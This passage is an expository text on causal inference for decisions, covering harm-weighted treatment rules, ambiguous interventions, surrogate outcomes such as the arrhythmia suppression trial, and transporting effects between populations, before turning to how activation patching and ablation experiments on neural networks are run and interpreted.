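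If no man took the drug, 21% would survive, yet 70% survived when men could choose, so the drug must have saved the other 49%. It can't save more than that, because only 49% survive when every man takes it. The average effect, which is the share saved minus the share killed, is 28 points, so the drug must kill 49 − 28 = 21% of men. Among women, the drug can save only those who took it and survived (19%) or avoided it and died (9%), which is at most 28%. The average effect for women is also 28 points, so the drug kills no women. The trial alone could not have revealed this difference between men and women. Mueller and Pearl add that if doctors could find a marker for the 21% of men whom the drug kills and not give it to them, male survival would rise from 49% to 70%.

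Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Their most direct argument is that fewer patients survive. Suppose a doctor treats a man only if his chance of benefit is more than three times his chance of harm. The chances are 0.49 and 0.21, so she withholds the drug, and 21% of her male patients survive instead of 49%. Any rule that departs from the average effect, given what the doctor knows about the patient, will save fewer people whenever it leads to a different choice.

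They also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened to a particular patient under the other option, unless the world is deterministic. They consider combining the trial and the survey unsafe in practice, because it requires the two groups of patients to be alike, including in which treatment they would choose.

Dawid and Senn then reanalyse the men's data without counterfactuals. The same numbers imply that men who would choose the drug never survive without it, and that men who would avoid it never survive with it. A doctor could therefore treat exactly the right men by asking each man what he wanted and looking at the average effects in the two groups. This is a good reply to the example, but it doesn't help a doctor whose patients' preferences don't predict how the drug will affect them.

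The argument about survivors depends on a value judgement. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case of Mueller and Pearl's in which harm gets no extra weight. Someone who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one already accepts that fewer people may survive. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that such preferences can satisfy a consistent set of axioms, and argues that statisticians should not tell decision makers what to value. But preferences can be consistent without being ones a doctor should have.

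A harder problem is that giving extra weight to harm requires a default. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* reports the objection that this notion of harm uses withholding treatment as the default. In the "many harmed" population, introducing the treatment helps 50% and harms 40%. If harm counts double, introducing it scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the doctor doesn't introduce it. But if everyone already takes the treatment, stopping it would help 40% and harm 50%, which scores 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so she doesn't stop it. Whether the same patients get the treatment therefore depends on whether they were already taking it, and a defender of the rule has to explain why that should matter.

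Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches always agree in their findings of harm, and that their supporters will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. Both sides have reason to look for measurable differences between patients. Suppose that half of the people in the trial carry a gene. Among carriers, 90% succeed with the treatment and 30% without it. Among the rest, 30% succeed with it and 70% without it. These rates average to the same 60% with treatment and 50% without it. Someone who counts harm double and someone who counts only successes would both treat only the carriers, and 80% of people would succeed.

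## Matching the estimate to the action, outcome and population at hand

A doctor who read that trial could treat only the gene carriers and expect success in 80% of her patients. She would be right if her clinic gives the treatment the way the trial did, her patients care about the outcome the trial counted as success, and they resemble the trial's patients in whatever determines how well the treatment works.

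### One name for several actions

The advice "lower your cholesterol" may describe more than one action. In a simplified example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it, so a person could lower the total by reducing either one.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
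|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A patient with high total cholesterol has a 30% risk of heart disease. If she lowers her total to medium by reducing LDL, her risk falls to 10%. If she lowers it to medium with a drug that reduces HDL instead, her risk rises to 80%. So P(heart disease | do(total = medium)) has no single value, even for someone who knows every number in the table.

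A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers who happened to use a drug that lowers LDL would report a risk of 10%, and their results wouldn't show that another drug could have produced a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report either figure alone. They suggest giving the whole range, assigning probabilities to the different ways of reaching the target, or admitting that the answer is unknown. Given the range or the probabilities, the patient again has to choose under partial identification.

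Other measurements can suggest that a variable has hidden versions. In the example, high HDL also causes a second disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 36% of those with the second disease would then have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. If only total cholesterol mattered for heart disease, the two percentages would be equal. An unrecorded confounder could also produce the gap, so the gap is a reason to look for hidden versions but doesn't prove that they exist.

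Whether an action is specific enough depends on the outcome. In one version of Spirtes and Scheines's cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Changing the total then has the same effect on heart disease however the patient does it, but its effect on a second disease still depends on how the patient does it. VanderWeele (2018), in *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, defines a well-defined intervention relative to a particular outcome and population.

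### Losing weight

The best-known dispute over vague actions is about obesity. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that observational studies of obesity and mortality don't specify which interventions on body mass index (weight divided by height squared) they compare. They imagined three trials that changed people's weight, one through exercise, one through diet and one through both. Death rates could differ between the trials even if participants reached the same weight in all three.

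This differs from the cholesterol case, because exercise has effects on health that don't go through weight at all:

exercise → weight → death, exercise → death

Pearl replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) that the effect of obesity is well defined, as the effect of do(weight), even if nobody specifies how to change weight. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), also object to limiting epidemiology to interventions that people can carry out. Researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave doctors an effective way to lower it.

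Both replies are persuasive about what counts as a cause, but they don't help much with choosing an action. Suppose a lower weight would by itself cut a person's ten-year risk of death by 2 percentage points. An exercise programme that achieves this weight cuts the risk by another 3 points through better fitness, while a slimming drug that achieves it adds 4 points through side effects. Overall, the programme lowers the risk by 5 points and the drug raises it by 2. An analyst could estimate the effect of do(weight) perfectly and still give the wrong advice about the drug, since do(weight) isn't one of the options. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) take a similar view in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, which defends Hernán's approach against its critics. They hold that an estimate blending many ways of changing obesity is relevant to scientific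 understanding but of limited value for immediate policy decisions.

### The study's own mix of versions

Someone who can't choose which version of a treatment people get may still want to know its average effect across versions. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, show that the usual estimate compares what would happen if everyone got the treatment with what would happen if everyone got the alternative, with versions distributed as they were in the study.

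Suppose a trial compares surgery with radiotherapy. One surgeon, who succeeds with 80% of her patients, does 70% of the operations, and a colleague who succeeds with 50% does the rest. Surgery therefore succeeds in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of cases, 6 points more than radiotherapy's 65%. This estimate is correct for the trial's mix of surgeons, but the mix could change if the health service offered surgery to everyone. If surgeons as good as the first could do only 30% of the operations, and surgeons like her colleague did the rest, surgery's success rate would fall to 59%, 6 points below radiotherapy's.

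VanderWeele and Hernán add that the alternative may have versions too. Radiotherapy's 65% could be an average of 63% on an old machine that treats nine patients in ten and 83% on a new one that treats the rest. The new machine would then do better than the best surgeon, although radiotherapy did worse than surgery in the trial.

Versions of a treatment also create confounding in observational data. A patient's health insurance might influence both whether she has surgery and which surgeon operates, without affecting her recovery in any other way. An analyst estimating the effect of surgery in general has to adjust for insurance, but one comparing individual surgeons with radiotherapy does not.

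### When every version points the same way

A vague action can still be the right choice if every version of it is better than the alternative. If radiotherapy succeeded in only 45% of cases, both surgeons would have higher success rates, by 35 and 5 percentage points. A patient who couldn't choose her surgeon should then have surgery, however likely she is to get the weaker one. But every version must still be better after subtracting the burdens of the action. If the burden of an operation is equivalent to 10 percentage points, surgery by the weaker surgeon is worse than radiotherapy.

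To use this argument, the decision maker needs to know the versions and have some evidence about each. People often lack both. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines researchers in the 1950s who don't know that cholesterol has components and whose studies give conflicting results about its effect. Such conflicts may be the first sign that a treatment has hidden versions.

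It is also risky to infer the sign of each version's effect from the sign of an overall estimate, or the reverse. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* that the estimated effect of a combined treatment can be negative even if every component has a positive effect, and even under random assignment. Their running example is the number of activities a child does outside school. Suppose that homework raises a skills score by 10 points and that music and sport raise it by 1 point each. If the children with one activity all do homework and those with two all do music and sport, their average gains are 10 and 2 points. Going from one activity to two then seems to lower the score by 8 points, because the comparison adds music and sport but removes homework.

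Caetano and colleagues found such mismatched comparisons in real data on children's time. For some of the marginal effects, these comparisons made up at least 30 to 40% of the weight, and estimates that left them out were roughly twice as large. A parent deciding whether to add music to a child's homework needs to compare children who do both with similar children who do only homework.

Dong advises continuing to use a mixed variable as long as the variation among its versions stays "within reasonable limits", because broad variables are easier to measure and apply more widely. For a decision, the variation is tolerable if no version that might occur would change which option is best.

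### Irregular heartbeats and deaths

Even when an action is precisely described, its well-established effect may be on a different outcome from the one the decision is about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths.

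The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that hope. The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats that caused few or no symptoms. They first gave the patients drugs openly and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. So by the stand-in measure, treatment had already worked in every patient they randomised. The 1991 final report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, covered 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months.

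| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. A rough 95% interval for the increase in mortality is 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but that could hardly explain the whole increase. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, and later stopped that part too, after an excess of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

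One explanation for a failure like this is that the stand-in was only a marker. A badly damaged heart may cause both extra beats and death, in which case suppressing the beats would not prevent death. Since these drugs increased deaths rather than merely failing to prevent them, they must also have affected survival by some other route, most likely by provoking more dangerous rhythms than the ones they suppressed.

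### What a stand-in measure has to show

Stand-in outcomes are attractive because they are quick and cheap to measure. A doctor can count extra heartbeats within days, but a trial would need about 2,600 patients in each arm to estimate an effect on mortality to within one percentage point, assuming death rates like those in the placebo group.

If effects add up and are the same for everyone, the effect of an action on the final outcome is

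(effect on the stand-in) × (effect of the stand-in on the outcome) + (effect by all other routes)

A trial that measures only the stand-in estimates the first term. The decision maker also needs evidence that the stand-in affects the outcome, after accounting for their common causes, and some limit on how much the action affects the outcome by other routes. Suppose that suppressing the beats alone would have saved one patient in 100. The trial's total of nearly five extra deaths per 100 would then mean that harm by other routes caused about six deaths per 100, which even an accurate count of heartbeats could not have detected.

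Even if there are no other routes, average effects can mislead when people differ. In this invented population, a treatment affects recovery only through the stand-in:

| | Group A (70% of people) | Group B (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of treatment on the stand-in | +0.50 | −0.30 | +0.26 |
| Effect of the stand-in on recovery | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.25 |
| Effect of treatment on recovery | +0.05 | −0.18 | −0.019 |

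The treatment improves the stand-in on average, and improving the stand-in helps everyone. But the treatment lowers the recovery rate, because it worsens the stand-in for the people whose recovery depends on it most. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Past trials of similar treatments can help if they measured both the stand-in and the outcome of interest, and the change in the first reliably predicted the change in the second. They are weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way, since it may have new side effects. Acting on a stand-in is easiest to justify when the disease is quickly fatal and has no other treatment, because patients have less to lose from the drug's unknown effects. The patients in the arrhythmia trial had few symptoms, and over 96% of those on placebo were alive at the end of follow-up, so the drugs could do far more harm than good.

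The trial also doesn't show that flecainide is bad for everyone. Doctors still prescribe it for some other rhythm disorders in people with otherwise healthy hearts.

### Carrying an effect to another population

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in papers published from 2011 onwards, worked out when an effect found in one population can be computed for another. They call this transporting the effect. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in the mix of some recorded characteristic z, such as age, and the formula is

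P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population. The trial supplies the result for each age group, and the target population supplies the weights.

Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 in young people and by 0.02 in old people, and 70% of the people in the trial were young. The trial finds an average effect of

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076

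In a town where only 20% of people are young, the effect would be

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036

If treating a person costs the equivalent of 0.05 recoveries, treating everyone yields a net gain of 0.026 recoveries per person in a population like the trial's, but a net loss of 0.014 per person in the town. Treating everyone is worse than treating nobody when fewer than 37.5% of people are young. In the town, treating only the young would be better than either, with a net gain of 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.01 recoveries per resident.

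Pearl and Bareinboim check whether the formula applies by adding a marker to the causal graph and drawing an arrow from it to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. An analyst who leaves out an arrow assumes that the variable responds to its causes in the same way in both populations. The formula is valid if the treatment doesn't affect z and if conditioning on z and the treatment blocks every path from the marker to the outcome once the analyst deletes the arrows into the treatment. More complicated cases need other formulas, which do-calculus can find if they exist. If the marker points directly at the outcome, the trial can't determine the effect in the target population without further assumptions.

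Adjusting for everything that differs between two places is therefore a mistake. In a hypothetical example, half the people in both a trial city and a target city are young, and the effect is again 0.10 for the young and 0.02 for the old. In the trial city, 90% of the young and 30% of the old own a smartphone, but owning one doesn't change how they respond. The average effect there is 0.08 among owners and 0.03 among everyone else. In the target city, everyone owns a smartphone. Re-weighting the trial results by ownership gives 0.08 for the target city, but the true effect is 0.06 in both cities because the age mix is the same. Ownership depends on both age and city, so conditioning on it makes age and city correlated.

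As with the back-door formula, the data must include every group in the sum. If nobody over 80 took part in the trial, we cannot estimate the effect on that group by reweighting the results.

### "It worked there"

Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) that a trial shows only that a policy worked somewhere. To conclude that it will work here, a decision maker has to know that the policy can play the same causal role here and that the supporting factors it needs are present. They compare a policy to flour, which contributes to a cake only if the other ingredients are there.

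In the 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to classes of 13 to 17 or of 22 to 25, and those in the smaller classes did better. California began cutting class sizes across the state in 1996. Schools there had to hire many teachers who weren't fully qualified and take over rooms intended for other purposes, and evaluators found at most small gains. The Tennessee experiment took place in schools with enough space and was too small to deplete the supply of good teachers.

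Their other main example is a project in Bangladesh that taught mothers about nutrition, modeled on a successful one in Tamil Nadu, India. It did little for the children. The Tamil Nadu project arguably worked because it taught the people who controlled children's food, who in that population were the mothers. In many of the Bangladeshi families, men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching mothers was not the same action there. The right description of an action can therefore depend on the population.

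A transport formula can account for a supporting factor once somebody has identified and measured it. Suppose smaller classes raise the pass rate by 10 points with a qualified teacher and not at all without one. If 60% of the new classes would have qualified teachers, the expected gain is 6 points. But in California, hiring for smaller classes changed the share of teachers who were qualified, so the formula should use the share after the policy, not last year's share. Also, if every class in a trial has a qualified teacher, researchers can't use its data to estimate the effect in classes without one, and they may not think to record a factor that never varies.

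The formal methods make the assumptions explicit and can be used to derive what follows from them, but they don't determine which factors belong in the graph. Cartwright and Hardie recommend asking how the policy is supposed to produce its effect and what could stop it at each step. This is good advice, but it gives no way to know when the list of factors is complete, so a cautious official could keep finding possible obstacles indefinitely.

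She doesn't need to be certain that the supporting factors are present, however. Suppose the effect is 0.076 if they are present and zero if they aren't, and the cost is 0.05 either way. Adopting the policy has positive expected value if the probability that they are present is above 0.05/0.076, or about 66%. She can concentrate on the factors that might bring the probability below that figure.

### Combining several studies for one decision

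A decision maker often has several studies, none of them from her own population. Meta-analysis, the usual response, pools the results to describe the studies as a group. Manski objects that doctors choose treatments for populations of patients, not populations of studies. Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026) build on this objection in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, looking for the weights for the studies that lead to the best decision in one target population.

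Ishihara and Kitagawa consider a planner who has an estimate and a standard error from each study and must adopt a policy for everyone or for no one. She adopts it if a weighted average of the estimates, net of costs, is at least zero. They derive the weights that minimise her largest possible regret, given limits on how much the effect can vary between populations. Under standard assumptions, their rule matches Yata's wherever Yata's gives a definite answer. Where Yata's rule randomises, theirs still gives a definite answer, and its worst-case regret isn't substantially larger.

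The way studies are weighted can affect whether the evidence favors a policy. In an invented example, a small study in a population just like the target population finds a net effect of −0.01 (standard error 0.03), and a large study in a quite different setting finds 0.08 (standard error 0.005). A standard meta-analysis that weights studies by precision alone gives the large study 97% of the weight. The resulting average is about 0.078, which makes a clear case for the policy.

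Now suppose that the effect in the distant population could differ from the target's by up to 0.10 in either direction. Minimising the worst-case mean squared error then puts 92% of the weight on the small study. The weighted average falls to −0.003, so the planner keeps the status quo. These weights are simpler to compute than Ishihara and Kitagawa's own, and their paper shows that the largest regret from using the simpler weights is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest achievable, however many studies there are.

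Ishihara and Kitagawa apply their rule to 14 randomised trials of job training from eight countries to decide whether Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru should adopt such a programme. The rule also lets the planner adjust for recorded differences between the studies, such as the participants' characteristics. She still has to assume a limit on how strongly those characteristics can influence the effect, because otherwise the worst case is unbounded. For planners who can't defend a particular limit, Ishihara and Kitagawa propose a way of setting it from the trial results. But if all the trials share a supporting factor that the target population lacks, the spread of their results won't reflect its absence.

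The limit on the difference between the populations' effects also has to cover differences between versions of the intervention, since no two countries run the same job-training course. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* warns that versions can affect how well a result carries over to new settings in ways that are hard to predict. One of its examples is "starting breastfeeding", which leads to different durations and types of feeding depending on who starts and why. In the two-study example, the planner would adopt the policy if she set the limit below about 0.085 and reject it otherwise. Her critics should therefore ask whether differences in the courses, the trainees and the local job market could plausibly add up to that much.

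## Running an ablation or patching experiment

A researcher who edits a neural network knows exactly what she changed, because she writes the intervention in code. But "switch off this component" is as vague as "lower your cholesterol". There are several ways to do it, and they can give very different results for the same component.

### The procedure

Take a language model that continues "The dog by the gate" with "is" rather than "are". A researcher wants to know which components carry the information that the subject is singular. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a procedure that would go like this:

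1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is "The dog by the gate" and the corrupted prompt is "The sheep by the gate", which leaves open how many animals there are.
2. Choose a component, such as one attention head.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the component's activation.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one. Later parts of the network then compute from the new value.
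5. Score the output, and compare it with the scores from ordinary runs on the two prompts.
6. Repeat for other components and other pairs of prompts.

A common choice of score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it converts the scores into probabilities. Here the logit difference is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Suppose it is 4 on the clean run, 0 on the corrupted run and 3 on the patched run. Then

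recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

A recovery of 0% means that the patch made no difference, and 100% means that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

Ablation needs only one prompt, which the researcher runs with and without the edit. In both kinds of experiment, she is estimating

average over prompts x of [ S(x, do(A = a)) − S(x) ]

where A is the component's activation, a is the replacement value and S is the score. (In patching, x is the corrupted prompt and a comes from the matching clean run.) This is an average treatment effect without the risk of hidden confounding, but it is only the average effect of this edit, on this score, over these prompts. If she changes any of the three, she is estimating a different quantity.

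### Which prompts to compare and average over

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

| Prompt that supplies the new activations | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | Where the model handles the landmark |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where it stores the language of the prompt |

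Neither comparison would reveal a component that represents only that the answer should be a place, because that component would behave the same way on all three prompts.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, by restoring the original outputs of its MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, and across their settings the peak was two to five times as high as with swapped subjects. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike any that occurred in training, and they recommend swaps. They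 don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, though, and swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

The average effect of an ablation depends on the mix of prompts, just as the average effect in a trial depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 3 when a plural noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The dog by the gates", and has no effect on other prompts. The average drop is 0.3 if 10% of the test prompts contain such a noun and 3 if all of them do, so the component could look negligible or essential depending on the choice of prompts.

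### What to put in place of the activation

In an invented network, a component has the value 10 when the subject is singular and 6 when it is plural, and the rest of the network computes a logit difference of 2 × (value − 8). If half of the prompts have singular subjects, ablating the component has these effects on a singular one:

| Replacement | Value | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
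| Zero | 0 | −16 |
| Average over prompts | 8 | 0 |
| Resampled from a random prompt | 10 or 6 | 4 or −4 |

Replacing the value with the average makes the model favor neither "is" nor "are", as we would expect if it had lost the information about number. Replacing it with zero makes the model favor "are" far more strongly than it ever does on a plural subject. Resampling gives the model the wrong information about number half of the time.

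Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage an ablation can do: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing leads the model to treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state it never reached in training. Replacing a component's output with its average can also spoof, since the component may never produce that value.

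Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that least damages the model's predictions on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the average damage from a random replacement is a weighted average of the damage from constants, and at least one of those constants must do no more damage than that average. They therefore attribute any extra damage from zero, average or resampled values to spoofing.

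"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared ablation methods in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as averaging and 18% as much as resampling. So most of the damage measured with the older methods came from something other than the loss of information.

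Finding the best constant takes some computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, ending early if the loss on a separate set of prompts stops improving.

The least damaging value is a sensible choice for measuring how much the model relies on a component's information. A company that plans to ship a model with the component set to zero instead needs to measure the effect of zeroing, because the spoofing would also affect its customers.

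### Which score to use

Suppose the corrupted prompt is now "The dogs by the gate", with a logit difference of −4, and the clean prompt still has a logit difference of 4. Two attention heads, A and B, each add 3 when patched. If "is" and "are" are the only likely continuations, the recovery depends on the score as follows:

| | Head A patched | Both heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 | 2 |
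| Recovery in logit difference | 38% | 75% |
| Recovery in probability of "is" | 26% | 90% |
| Recovery in accuracy | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. If heads A and B contribute equally to the logit difference, but it crosses zero only when head B is added, measuring accuracy makes head A seem to do nothing and head B seem to do everything. Probability is smoother but still distorts the comparison, because the same change in logit difference moves it a lot when the two answers are close and very little when one is already far ahead.

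Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploring which components matter. Accuracy is better suited to a final check, since people often care whether the model gets the answer right. Zhang and Nanda add that measuring probability can fail to reveal components that make the right answer less likely. On a corrupted prompt, the right answer's probability may already be near zero, so it has little room to fall.

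The logit difference can mislead too. If a patch breaks the model so that it no longer prefers either verb, the logit difference rises from −4 to 0 and the recovery is 50%, even though the patch has restored nothing. Checking the probability of "is" separately would expose the problem, because a broken model would spread its probability over thousands of other words.

Even after choosing a score, the researcher has to decide how to average it. Suppose she has two pairs of prompts:

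| | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Pair 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −100% |

The average of the two recoveries is −12.5%. If she averages the logit differences first and then calculates one recovery, she gets 2.5/4.5, or 56%. If she limits each recovery to between 0% and 100% before averaging, she gets 37.5%. The three results differ because the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts in pair 2, so calculating that pair's recovery means dividing by a small number.

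### Restoring a signal and removing it

Researchers can patch a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether restoring that component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. To test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, they can patch a corrupted activation into a clean run or ablate the component.

Two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda show how different the answers can be. In both, components A and B can each detect a singular subject, and the logit difference is 4 when the circuit works and 0 when it doesn't. A signal from either component is enough in one circuit, while the other needs both.

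| | Remove A from a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4: no change | 4: full recovery |
| Both are needed | 0: behaviour lost | 0: no recovery |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, a researcher who only removes components one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Restoring them one at a time leads to the same mistake when both are needed. Testing pairs would reveal the components' role in both cases, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs.

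Restoring one component can also fully recover a behaviour that depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its stored activation already includes the effect of the head's output. Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour.

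### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Disagreement doesn't require an all-or-nothing circuit. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies an idealised network in which components simply add their contributions to the output. Call the prompt that supplies the activation the donor and the prompt that gets it the receiver. Then

change from patching = contribution on the donor − contribution on the receiver

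change from ablation = −(contribution on the receiver)

Neither quantity limits the other. In Khemais's construction, adapted to the grammar example, two components each contribute −0.5 to the logit difference on "The dogs by the gate" and +1 on "The dog by the gate". If nothing else contributes, the totals are −1 and 2, so the model correctly predicts "are" for the first phrase and "is" for the second.

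1. Patch one component from the dog prompt into the dogs prompt. The total becomes −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the model switches to "is".
2. Ablate one component on the dogs prompt. The total becomes −0.5, and the model still chooses "are".

Each component looks decisive when patched but dispensable when ablated. The opposite happens if a component contributes −2 on both prompts and everything else adds up to +1 on the dogs prompt. Patching that component changes nothing, but ablating it raises the total from −1 to +1 and switches the verb.

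Khemais ablates a component by editing the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, whereas patching changes activations during a single run. The results differ because patching inserts another prompt's contribution and ablation inserts none. Editing weights instead of activations doesn't cause the disagreement, since Khemais proves that, for one component, removing a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activation and recomputing the rest.

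The same disagreement appeared in a small network that Khemais trained to look up values in a list. Each query named an entry either plainly or in code. Patching the first layer's MLP from one kind of query into the other gave a median recovery of 104% and changed the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais ablated the weights feeding that MLP, the network still correctly answered 57% of the kind of query that had received the patch.

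Removing more components can reverse the error. In another of these networks, removing one attention head made the network misread 93% of plain queries as coded. Removing the same head together with an MLP made it misread 98% of coded queries as plain, but it read the plain queries correctly. The idealised theory assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, but an MLP after an attention head responds to the head's output. Across 39 ablations, the larger this interaction was, the worse the theory predicted the edited network's answers.

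### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed in experiments on factual recall that after researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might have taught it to cope with missing parts. According to a figure cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, other components made up about 70% of the lost effect.

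Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference. If later components compensate for 70% of that contribution when the head is ablated, the logit difference falls by only 0.6. This figure correctly describes the effect of removing the head, but it greatly understates how much the head contributes in the intact model.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the same effect in individual attention heads of the language model Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed partial compensation, and ablating them still changed the logits slightly but noticeably. So compensation makes important components look weaker, but ablation can usually still detect them. Khemais cites more recent work by Gong and colleagues, who studied nine models and found that dormant backup components distort importance scores based on first-order approximations.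 These approximations extrapolate from the effect of very small changes.

### Comparing the edit with a placebo

Damage from an ablation doesn't show that the component was useful, because pushing the activations equally far in an arbitrary direction might have done as much harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

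1. Replace a block's output with its average, and record the change to each number in that output. In a block with three numbers, the change might be (3, 0, −4).
2. Make a control edit by shuffling the changes, for example to (−4, 3, 0). It has the same overall size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed.
3. Subtract the accuracy lost under the control edit from the accuracy lost under the real ablation. The result, which Kousar and Zia call the content effect, is positive if the real ablation does more damage.

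They applied this to MambaVision-T, which mixes information using both attention and Mamba, and to two models that use only attention. For each model they also calculated a content share, the size of the content effects relative to the damage, after correcting for noise.

| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy lost per ablated block (percentage points) | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
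| Blocks with a significant content effect | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Content share | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

The content effect averaged −0.016 percentage points across MambaVision-T's blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. On average, then, the real ablations were almost exactly as harmful as the shuffled ones, partly because they did so little harm at all. Relative to the damage, MambaVision-T's content effects were about as large as Swin-T's. The finding also depends on using accuracy as the score. When Kousar and Zia used the log-probability of the correct class instead, almost every block in MambaVision-T showed a content effect.

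Shuffling is an imperfect control. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled edits reduced accuracy by 10.1 points on average, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4, probably because shuffling moved large changes into places where the numbers are normally small. As a check, Kousar and Zia ran a second control that kept every change in its place and flipped some of the signs. Relying on one random shuffle can also give a misleading estimate. For Swin-T's first block, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.

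MambaVision-T's attention blocks do make a specific contribution. Removing all six at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time. Shuffling the edits to these blocks, while keeping them aligned with each other as the real ones were, lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points. Single removals missed most of what the group contributes, as in the toy circuit where either component is enough.

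### Error bars for a search in progress

A researcher who tests 100 prompts has only a sample of the prompts she cares about, so she needs an interval as well as an average. Suppose the score always lies between 0 and 1. With n prompts drawn at random, a standard formula gives an interval that contains the true average with probability at least 1 − δ:

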